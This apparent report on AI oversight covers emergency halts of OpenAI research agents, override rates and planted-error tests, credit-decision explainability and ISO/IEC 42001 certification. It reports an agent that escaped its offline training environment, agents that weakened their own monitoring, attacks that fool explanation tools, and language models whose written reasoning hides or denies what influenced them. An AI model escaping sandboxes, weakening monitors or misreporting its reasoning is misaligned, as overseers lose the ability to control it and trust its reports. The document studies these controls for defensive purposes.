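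Two features of the design make the claim more credible. Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on a researcher having built a stop function into a particular program. The design also halts the output of frontier research jobs if Control Room fails. These are descriptions rather than test results, and the claim covers only research jobs, not the public's use of ChatGPT.

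Thirty-five seconds is short for a person but can be long for a large group of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. If 1,000 agents each take two actions a second, they will take

1,000 × 2 × 35 = 70,000 actions

before the last one stops. OpenAI has run much larger groups. 日本時事新聞 reports that it put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At the same invented rate, they would take 700,000 actions.

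These totals are upper limits. If stored permissions last up to 35 seconds and expire at evenly spread times, the average agent stops after 17.5 seconds, and 1,000 agents take about 35,000 actions. Most would probably be harmless, such as opening a file. But a single action can do damage, and nobody can review tens of thousands of actions while the halt takes effect.

### What a reviewer would need

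OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, a kind of structured argument, as an "aspirational north star". A reviewer who wanted to rely on the 35-second figure in a safety case would need five more pieces of information.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Test conditions | A halt may be quick for one idle job but slow for 10,000 busy agents or during a network fault. |
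| Number of trials | A few successful drills are compatible with frequent failures. |
| Worst case | An average of 20 seconds could include one halt that took ten minutes. |
| Actions already sent to other systems | Stopping the model's output does not recall an email or end a program that an agent has started on another machine. |
| Time from the problem to the order | The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or an automatic rule, decides to intervene. |

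By the same calculation as for the car crossings, 60 independent drills with no late halts would still be compatible with a true late-halt rate of about 5%.

The longest time in a set of drills is also not a true worst case. Suppose a company runs *n* drills and then has to halt a job in earnest under the same conditions. Each of the *n* + 1 halts is equally likely to be the slowest, so the chance that the real one takes longer than every drill is

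1 / (*n* + 1).

After 20 drills, this is about 5%. In a real emergency the chance may be higher, since whatever caused the emergency might also slow the halt. A limit built into the software can be stronger evidence than a few drills. If no stored permission can last longer than 35 seconds, and every job depends on one, the limit holds however busy the system is. The reviewer would then want to inspect the code and try to find a job that escapes the limit.

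The record of a halted job should follow the actions the model had already started until their effects end. An agent might have started a calculation that runs for hours without further output from the model, or updated half the entries in a database. Stopping partway through the update could leave the database in a worse state than finishing or undoing it. A good drill would therefore record when the output stopped, when the last effect ended, and what staff had to repair.

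### From the problem to the order

The time before someone orders an AI system halted can be much longer than the halt itself. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline. The table shows the timings from *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), converted to minutes after the agent's first successful outside query.

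| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Monitoring system raises an alert | 12 minutes |
| Staff member acknowledges the alert | 15 minutes |
| Staff end the run by hand | 162 minutes |

The run should have stopped automatically but did not. A 35-second halt would have taken less than 0.5 per cent of the total time. Control Room could have saved most of the two and a half hours after the alert if staff decided early to stop the run and then struggled to end it, but almost none of that time if they spent it deciding whether to stop.

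OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in that window. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. At two actions a second, 1,000 agents would take 3.6 million actions in 30 minutes, compared with 70,000 in the following 35 seconds. A company could therefore limit the damage far more by detecting problems sooner than by eliminating the 35 seconds.

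In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so a description of a control can become outdated. California's governor signed an executive order on 18 September that, according to Stan, tells officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The date of the last check would be among the most useful entries in the resulting file.

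### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

In most oversight, a person such as a dispatcher, doctor or loan officer reviews one output at a time and accepts, changes or rejects it, rather than halting the system. The override rate is the share of outputs that the person changes or rejects. Companies can easily collect it from their logs, but a low rate can result from an inattentive overseer as well as from a good system.

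Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer changes by mistake. Then

override rate = (*e* × *s*) + ((1 − *e*) × *f*).

The override rate alone gives an organisation one equation with three unknowns. In the invented example below, two ambulance services each use a system to rank 10,000 calls.

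| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls ranked wrongly | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors that dispatchers corrected | 90 | 100 |
| Correct rankings that dispatchers changed by mistake | 10 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 10 | 900 |

Both services can truthfully report that dispatchers changed only 1% of rankings. At service A, the system is accurate and dispatchers catch nine in ten of its errors. At service B, dispatchers catch one in ten, and 90 times as many errors get through.

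High override rates are just as ambiguous. Doctors who prescribe by computer get warnings about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The doctors may have ignored good advice, or the software may have shown them warnings that did not matter.

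Experts can review a sample of overrides to judge whether they were appropriate. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) did this for outpatient prescriptions in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*. Doctors had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and the reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they classified to be appropriate. Such a review is much more informative than the override rate alone, but it cannot reveal the errors that an overseer accepted, which are the most likely to cause harm.

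### Planted errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its overseers miss by inserting outputs it knows to be wrong among the ordinary ones and counting how many the overseers catch. Airports use a similar method. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage, then displays a message to the screener that the weapon was a test.

Suppose an ambulance service plants 50 wrong rankings and its dispatchers catch 18. The catch rate is 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%. Even this small sample is enough to rule out that the dispatchers are as good as those at service A or as poor as those at service B. Service A's dispatchers would be expected to catch about 45 of the 50, and service B's about five.

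The service can also use the result to estimate how many real errors got through. If dispatchers catch 36% of real errors and corrected 100 over the same period, there were about 100 / 0.36 ≈ 278 in all, so they missed about 178. The two ends of the confidence interval give a range of about 100 to 320 missed errors. Software engineers have used the same reasoning since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program after a review.

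The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the service plants only absurd mistakes, such as a cardiac arrest in the lowest class, dispatchers will catch most of them and the catch rate will be too high. Planting errors based on past ones would be more realistic, but these can include only the kinds of error that someone eventually discovered.

How often errors occur also affects how well people catch them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered images. When half the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. A test in which one output in five is wrong may therefore overstate how well people catch rare errors in ordinary work. To test at a realistic rate of one error in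 100, the service would need to mix its 50 planted errors into 5,000 rankings.

The service also needs to record how often dispatchers change correct rankings, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. No planted error must affect a patient, so the service could use recordings of past calls on a training screen or have a second dispatcher handle the real call. Dispatchers may behave differently on a training screen because they know it is a test, but that is better than risking a late ambulance.

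### Experiments on human oversight

Researchers have used deliberate errors to study how well professionals oversee AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 46% with wrong ones.

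The fall in the radiologists' scores may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised their earlier scores above what they would have been without help. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time. A hospital file entry such as "an experienced radiologist checks every result" would give a patient little idea of that risk.

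Training is a common remedy for automation bias, and Article 14's emphasis on awareness of that bias also supports it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. This group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice. The training therefore did not eliminate over-reliance, though it may have reduced it; the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

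*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a less discouraging result. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms. The finding also does not rule out that participants relied too much on both kinds of adviser.

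*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Overseers who are worse at the task than the system can therefore make its results worse by overriding it. An organisation that responded to a low override rate by telling staff to override more often could end up with more errors.

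The experiments measure how accurately people judge individual outputs, which is only part of controllability. Someone who corrects diagnoses poorly may still be able to switch off a system that has clearly failed. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about case-by-case review than about emergency stops.

### Do oversight rules give false assurance?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm. They may make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, because human oversight seems to protect against the flaws. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who accepted the output, even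 if that official had little chance of spotting the error.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives should then be able to review that justification and reject it. Under this proposal, an agency could no longer rely on the statement "a trained officer reviews each decision" and would need evidence such as the results of a planted-error test.

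One reply is that oversight fails for reasons that designers can address. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) says an overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A dispatcher who has ten seconds per call and whose manager complains about every override lacks much of this. If that dispatcher failed, it would be weak evidence that one with more time and support would also fail.

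*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them make a decision before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation with the advice, but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the versions that helped them most, so an employer might be tempted to drop those versions.

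In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux treats the evidence of human failure as a reason to oversee the overseers. Laux recommends arrangements that do not depend on any one person being competent and honest, including collective decisions, limited terms of office and accountability for mistakes. Several overseers who work independently may catch errors that one would miss. If each catches 36% of errors and their misses are unrelated, two will catch 1 − 0.64² ≈ 59%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since errors that fool one dispatcher are likely to fool another.

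Green's argument is most convincing where the file only describes the oversight. Catching 36% of errors is better than catching none, and a buyer who knows the figure can decide whether the system is accurate enough for that to suffice. The assurance becomes false when the buyer reads "a human reviews every decision" and assumes the human catches nearly everything.

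## Explainability: giving reasons for a credit decision

A loan officer who reviews an AI system's output needs an explanation of how the system reached it, and the applicant may have a legal right to one. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific and accurate reasons. Software can generate reasons for almost any model, but those reasons may have little connection to what the model based its output on, so a lender can have an explanation on file for every refusal without knowing why its model refuses people.

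### What, how and why

NIST distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often treat as one property. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the result means to the user. Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan. A transparent lender tells the applicant that a model scored the application, and on what data. To explain how the system made the decision, the lender would add that the model raised its estimate of the risk of default mainly because of the applicant's income. To explain why, the lender might say that people with that income have often failed to repay loans of this size.

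Colorado's new AI law mostly concerns what data goes into a credit decision. Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes. A customer could spot a wrong salary in that data, but could not tell which of, say, 200 items led to the denial.

A NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes four principles for systems meant to be explainable. The last column gives an invented example of a system failing each principle.

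| Principle | Requirement | Failure by a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output. | "We regret that we cannot help you." |
| Meaningful | The intended reader understands the explanation. | "Feature 212 had an attribution of 0.4." |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. | "Your income was too low", when the model reacted to the postcode |
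| Knowledge limits | The system works only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. | A refusal for a farmer from a model built for people on salaries |

A system that gives a false reason still meets the first principle, which sets no standard of quality. Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy. The lender in the third row may have been right to expect a default but given the wrong reason for expecting it. The principles can also conflict, since a full account of a complex model may be accurate but too hard for the applicant to understand.

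TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the international specification on explainability, appeared in September 2025. It defines explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. A model can therefore be explainable to its engineers but not to applicants who are refused credit. The specification uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for what NIST divides into separate concepts, and it offers guidance on methods, their evaluation and their limitations. INCITS (2026), the American committee for information-technology standards, has adopted it unchanged.

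A March 2025 draft of the specification (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguished a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which identifies a factor that would have been enough to produce the decision, whether or not that factor played any part. Under the draft, an explanation could express either. For a lender, "You missed two payments last year" might be a justification for refusing credit even if the model never used the payment record.

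### What a refusal letter must contain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that "you did not reach our qualifying score" and "our internal policy" are not acceptable reasons under the rule.

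The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender not leave out any principal reason. If the model marked someone down for the age of their car, the letter has to mention that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

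The CFPB also publishes sample letters with checklists of common reasons, but ticking the nearest reason is not enough. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks, which has to write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". A lender also cannot satisfy the rule by passing on the "key factors" behind a credit score it bought from a credit bureau, though a separate law may require it to disclose those too.

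None of these provisions exempts complex models. The CFPB explained this in two circulars, one on complex algorithms and one on the sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty to give reasons remains in place.

Other parts of Regulation B have changed. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit over the CFPB's decision to eliminate or narrow three protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal for those changes dealt with discriminatory effects, special credit programmes and statements that discourage applicants, not with refusal letters. Better Markets, which lobbies for stricter financial regulation, complains that new federal guidance on AI in banks does not address unexplained refusals, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to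 protect loan applicants* (2026).

### Dividing a score among its factors

To name the principal reasons for a decision, a lender has to rank the factors by how much each contributed. This is fairly easy when the score is a sum of points. In many newer models, however, factors interact. If a debt counts for more when the applicant's income is low, for example, it is unclear how much of the result to attribute to the debt and how much to the income.

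Shapley values are the best-known answer. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the proceeds of joint work. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to machine learning in a method called SHAP. Let *n* be the number of features and *v*(S) the model's output when it knows only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

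φ(*i*) = Σ [|S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain *i*. The factorials give the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The formula is therefore the average change in the output when *i* joins, over every order in which the features could arrive.

For example, a model might estimate the chance of default from income and debt. For one applicant, it gives 0.2 with no features, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.8 with both.

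| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. Income is the main reason for the high estimate. With 30 features there are about a billion sets to evaluate, so the software usually relies on samples or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

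Most models cannot run with a feature missing. To calculate the output for "debt alone", the software typically fills in the incomes of other applicants and averages the results, so the answer depends on who those applicants are. The CFPB's commentary similarly accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, with all applicants, or any method with substantially similar results. The invented figures below show how the choice of comparison group can change the order of the reasons.

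| | Applicant's points | Average, applicants who only just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 18 (shortfall 8) | 20 (shortfall 10) |
| Existing debts | 12 | 17 (shortfall 5) | 25 (shortfall 13) |

One method ranks employment first and the other ranks debts first, and the lender may lawfully use either. (For a score that adds up points, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed.) Listing both factors in the letter avoids the problem here, but with 30 factors the choice of method could determine which four the applicant is told about.

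Shapley values also explain the score rather than the decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.6. In the earlier example, a typical income would lower the applicant's estimate to about 0.3, and typical debts would lower it to about 0.5, so either change alone would have avoided a refusal. If the limit were 0.4, only the change in income would have done so. The Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.2 with either limit. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision.

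### Testing an explanation

In the Playbook entry for MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests that organisations record the model's type, features, training algorithm, decision thresholds, proposed uses, and training and evaluation data. Much of this can go in a model card, a short standard description of a model. NIST also suggests using a variety of explanation methods, such as charts, measures of feature importance or a simpler model extracted from the original.

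These entries describe the model and the method. NIST also suggests testing the explanations, because they "may not accurately summarize complex systems". It names the properties to test but doesn't define them, so the meanings and tests in the table are one possible interpretation.

| Property | Meaning | Possible test for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation matches what the model does, for one applicant (local) or in general (global). | Change the factors named in the letter and see whether the score improves. |
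| Consistency | Similar applicants get similar explanations, and repeating the analysis gives the same result. | Explain one refusal 20 times with different random samples. |
| Resistance to manipulation | Nobody can disguise a harmful model by gaming the explanation software. | Have an outsider build a model that relies on sex, and see whether the explanations reveal it. |
| Interpretability | The intended readers understand the explanation. | Ask applicants what they would change before applying again. |

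As with resilience, the documentation questions cover none of these results. They concern the level of explainability required, how often to check the model, where the data came from and what information outsiders can get.

A lender may file a fidelity test and still give applicants the wrong reasons for its decisions. In a hypothetical case, a lender has an opaque model, trains a simple set of rules to imitate it, and takes the reasons in its letters from those rules. The rules agree with the model on 95% of 10,000 past applications, and the lender files this result as a fidelity test.

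| | Model approved | Model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules approved | 9,000 | 500 |
| Rules refused | 0 | 500 |

The rules agree with the model on every approval but on only half of the refusals. For 500 applicants, the lender is explaining a refusal with rules that would have approved the loan. The 95% figure is correct, but it mostly measures agreement on approvals, and the letters go to people who were refused. Even for the other 500 refused applicants, the rules and the model may have reached the same outcome for different reasons. The model may have used an applicant's postcode while the rules used income, which tends to vary with postcode. In the terms of the ISO/IEC draft, the lender would then have a justification but not a rationale.

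### Manipulated and conflicting explanations

A lender could also produce false explanations on purpose. LIME, a popular tool, makes many altered copies of an application, has the model score them and fits a simple formula to the scores. SHAP also substitutes values. Many of the altered applications, such as one from a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, look unlike any real one.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the tools' reliance on altered cases. They trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones, then built classifiers that discriminated only on the real ones. In a test on German credit data, the classifier used sex to decide real cases and the size of repayments relative to income to decide altered ones. Because the tools mostly tested the classifier on altered cases, they tended to report the harmless factor. The methodworked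 better against LIME than against SHAP.

*Preventing Deception with Explanation Methods Using Focused Sampling* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2022) proposes a defence that makes the altered cases more realistic and so harder to detect. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) proposes checking for signs that a model treats altered cases differently. *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes a different attack, which leaves the model unchanged but selects the comparison applicants so that a sensitive feature appears to matter less. An auditor can prevent this attack by drawing the comparison group independently, and an auditor who can read the code has a good chance of finding a hidden detector. These attacks require a dishonest lender, and they are not evidence that ordinary explanations are false.

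Even an honest lender can get conflicting reasons for the same decision from different explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six of these methods and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. Twenty-one of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the study had met such conflicts in their own work and had no agreed way to resolve them.

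Later research helped explain the disagreement. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all approximate the model with something simpler, but over different ranges of nearby cases, so two methods can disagree because they measure different things. A lender can still choose whichever explanation is convenient, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A lender has much less freedom to do this if it fixes its method in advance and records why it chose it.

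*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more serious limit. For sufficiently complex models, SHAP and some related methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small rise in a feature would raise the output. The paper also finds that querying the model directly can work better once the question is precise. A lender that wants to know whether lower debts would have changed a decision can lower the debts in the application and run the model again.

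### When a language model states its own reasons

A lender might also have a language model read an applicant's letters and bank statements, recommend a decision and write out its reasoning. The written reasoning is much easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but the steps it describes may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

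At such rates, the absence of a factor from the reasoning is weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant's sex influenced a refusal. If sex appears in the model's reasoning in 25% of the cases where it influenced the decision, and never where it didn't, its absence should lower the auditor's estimate only to 43%.

Failures are rarer on ordinary questions without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one argument could not have been the real basis for its answers. They found such patterns in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended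 reasoning. The method detects only contradictions, so it would miss a model that consistently marked down women.

Task difficulty also affects whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, used hints that were harder to use. When a model could not use a hint without working through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint. A model can probably react to an applicant's name without any such work, so this result gives lenders little reason to expect that the written reasoning would reveal the name's influence.

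*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on hiring, university admissions and loan approval. The researchers changed one detail of an application at a time to find details that shifted a model's decision but did not appear in its stated reasons. Across the three tasks, these included gender, race and religion, as well as less expected ones such as how formally the applicant wrote. Asking a model directly may not reveal these influences. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026), models denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers.

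*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It measured whether reading a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decisions on related cases. Across 18 models and 7,000 such cases, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's unaided accuracy and perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations were badly misleading. Such explanations can help an auditor decide what to test, but on this evidence a lender should not copy them into refusal letters unchecked.

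### Should lenders use opaque models at all?

These tests are needed because the explanation is separate from the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model would be identical to it. Phillips and colleagues summarise her position as being that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is equally accurate.

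Rudin argues that interpretable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones, though others expect a trade-off. In one example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on home-equity loans and invited researchers to build opaque models and explain them. Rudin's team built an interpretable model instead, and it was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

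By contrast, *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) presents a theoretical model in which restricting lenders to fully transparent algorithms is inefficient if complex ones perform sufficiently better and the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's. In tests on consumer-lending data, complex models did better than simple ones for both the lender and the regulator, provided the regulator used explanation tools aimed at a specific concern, such as racial disparities. General-purpose explanations worked less well. A related study for the research group FinRegLab, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Some could reliably identify the features behind a refusal, even for complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything.

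The two sides disagree partly about how much accuracy an opaque model adds, which a lender can measure on its own data. If the gain is negligible, Rudin's case is very strong, because the reasons can then come straight from the model. If the opaque model would safely approve many more people, refusing to use it harms them, and testing it carefully may be the better choice. NIST advises using inherently explainable approaches "when possible or available". For ordinary credit data, which is tables of numbers, it seems reasonable to make the lender show the gain before using an opaque model. The argument is weaker for systems that read documents, where interpretable models have a poorer record.

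A model can mislead people even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had about 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. They were also worse at noticing its serious mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

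### Showing that the reasons are real and that people understand them

A lender that claims its refusals are explainable should first record its method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The record should include the software version, the comparison group, any random settings and the rule for choosing which factors go in the letter. The lender should make these choices before it sees the results.

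The lender would next test fidelity on held-out cases, which are applications not used to build the model or choose the method. It could take 500 held-out refusals, reset the factors named in each letter to typical values for approved applicants, and run the model again. Suppose this reverses 410 refusals, while resetting the same number of randomly chosen factors reverses 60. The stated reasons would then account for 82% of the refusals (with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85%), compared with 12% for the random factors. The lender would also need to check that the altered applications are realistic and examine the 90 refusals that did not change. Some of those applicants may have been far below the approval threshold for many reasons, but others may have received the wrong reasons.

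The last test is whether readers understand the letter. Setting them a task is better than asking whether they found it clear, because Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. The lender could give one group of volunteers letters with reasons and another group letters without, and ask both which of several changes would most improve the applicant's chances. The lender can use the model to find the correct answers. Readers may do badly with a letter that gives "length of residence" as its reason, since they have to guess whether the applicant had lived there for too short a time. Regulation B allows that wording, because a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

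## ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation

Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard that ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. They examine policies, records and working practices, but do not test how well a model performs. A borrower or business partner may well see a lender's certificate, but rarely sees how the lender tested its refusal letters. Some companies announce the certificate as a product achievement, although it applies to the organisation.

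### Clauses, controls and the statement of applicability

SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a Slovenian catalogue entry for the European edition, gives the scope as requirements and guidance for "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" an AI management system. The term means an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI, not a piece of software. (The quality-management system in the EU AI Act is the subject of a separate European standard.)

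To be certified, an organisation has to meet the requirements in all seven clauses from 4 to 10. Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a guide from an American certifier, notes that each clause has its own theme. The organisation works out its context, including whom its AI affects (clause 4). Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (5). It plans how to deal with risks and sets objectives (6), provides people and resources (7) and carries out the plans (8). It then monitors the results, audits itself and has managers review the findings (9), and corrects what went wrong (10).

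Annex A adds 38 reference controls, which are measures for dealing with risks, such as keeping event logs or checking suppliers. The organisation decides from its own risk assessment which controls it needs, compares them with Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked any, and may add others. It then lists the controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each one. For example, a company that only uses other firms' models might leave out the control on documenting a system's design. The statement is useful to a buyer because it shows which controls the company left out, but the company need not publish it.

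### The main records

The table lists five records an auditor would expect to find, with the clauses or controls they come from. The last column gives an example, for the firm that makes the ambulance service's call-ranking system, of a question that might remain unanswered even when the record is complete.

| Record | Source | Content | What it might leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6.1.2, 8.2 | What could go wrong, how likely it is and how serious | Whether the estimates are right |
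| Risk treatment | 6.1.3, 8.3 | The controls chosen for each risk, and the results of applying them | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable to callers |
| System impact assessment | 6.1.4, 8.4 | Consequences for individuals, groups and society | Whether the firm asked anyone who might be harmed |
| Verification and validation | A.6.2.4 | Test methods, and criteria for using them | Whether the pass mark suits the control room |
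| Event logs | A.6.2.8 | What the system did, at least while in use | Whether anyone reads the logs |

The risk assessment and the impact assessment overlap, but a risk assessment can include dangers to the firm itself, such as losing a contract, while the impact assessment concerns the people outside it. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, whom and what to consider, and how to document it, including foreseeable misuse.

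ISO/IEC 23894 covers the risk assessment in more depth. It adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI and suggests ways to identify, analyse and treat risks. Because it is only guidance, auditors do not certify organisations against it. The firm could use 23894 as its method for meeting 42001's risk-management requirements.

### An audit, step by step

If the firm applies for a certificate, its certifier has to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation body, assesses certifiers with a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces many clauses from both standards.

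In stage 1, the auditors read the firm's documents to see how it has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. If they find gaps, they tell the firm and may postpone the next stage.

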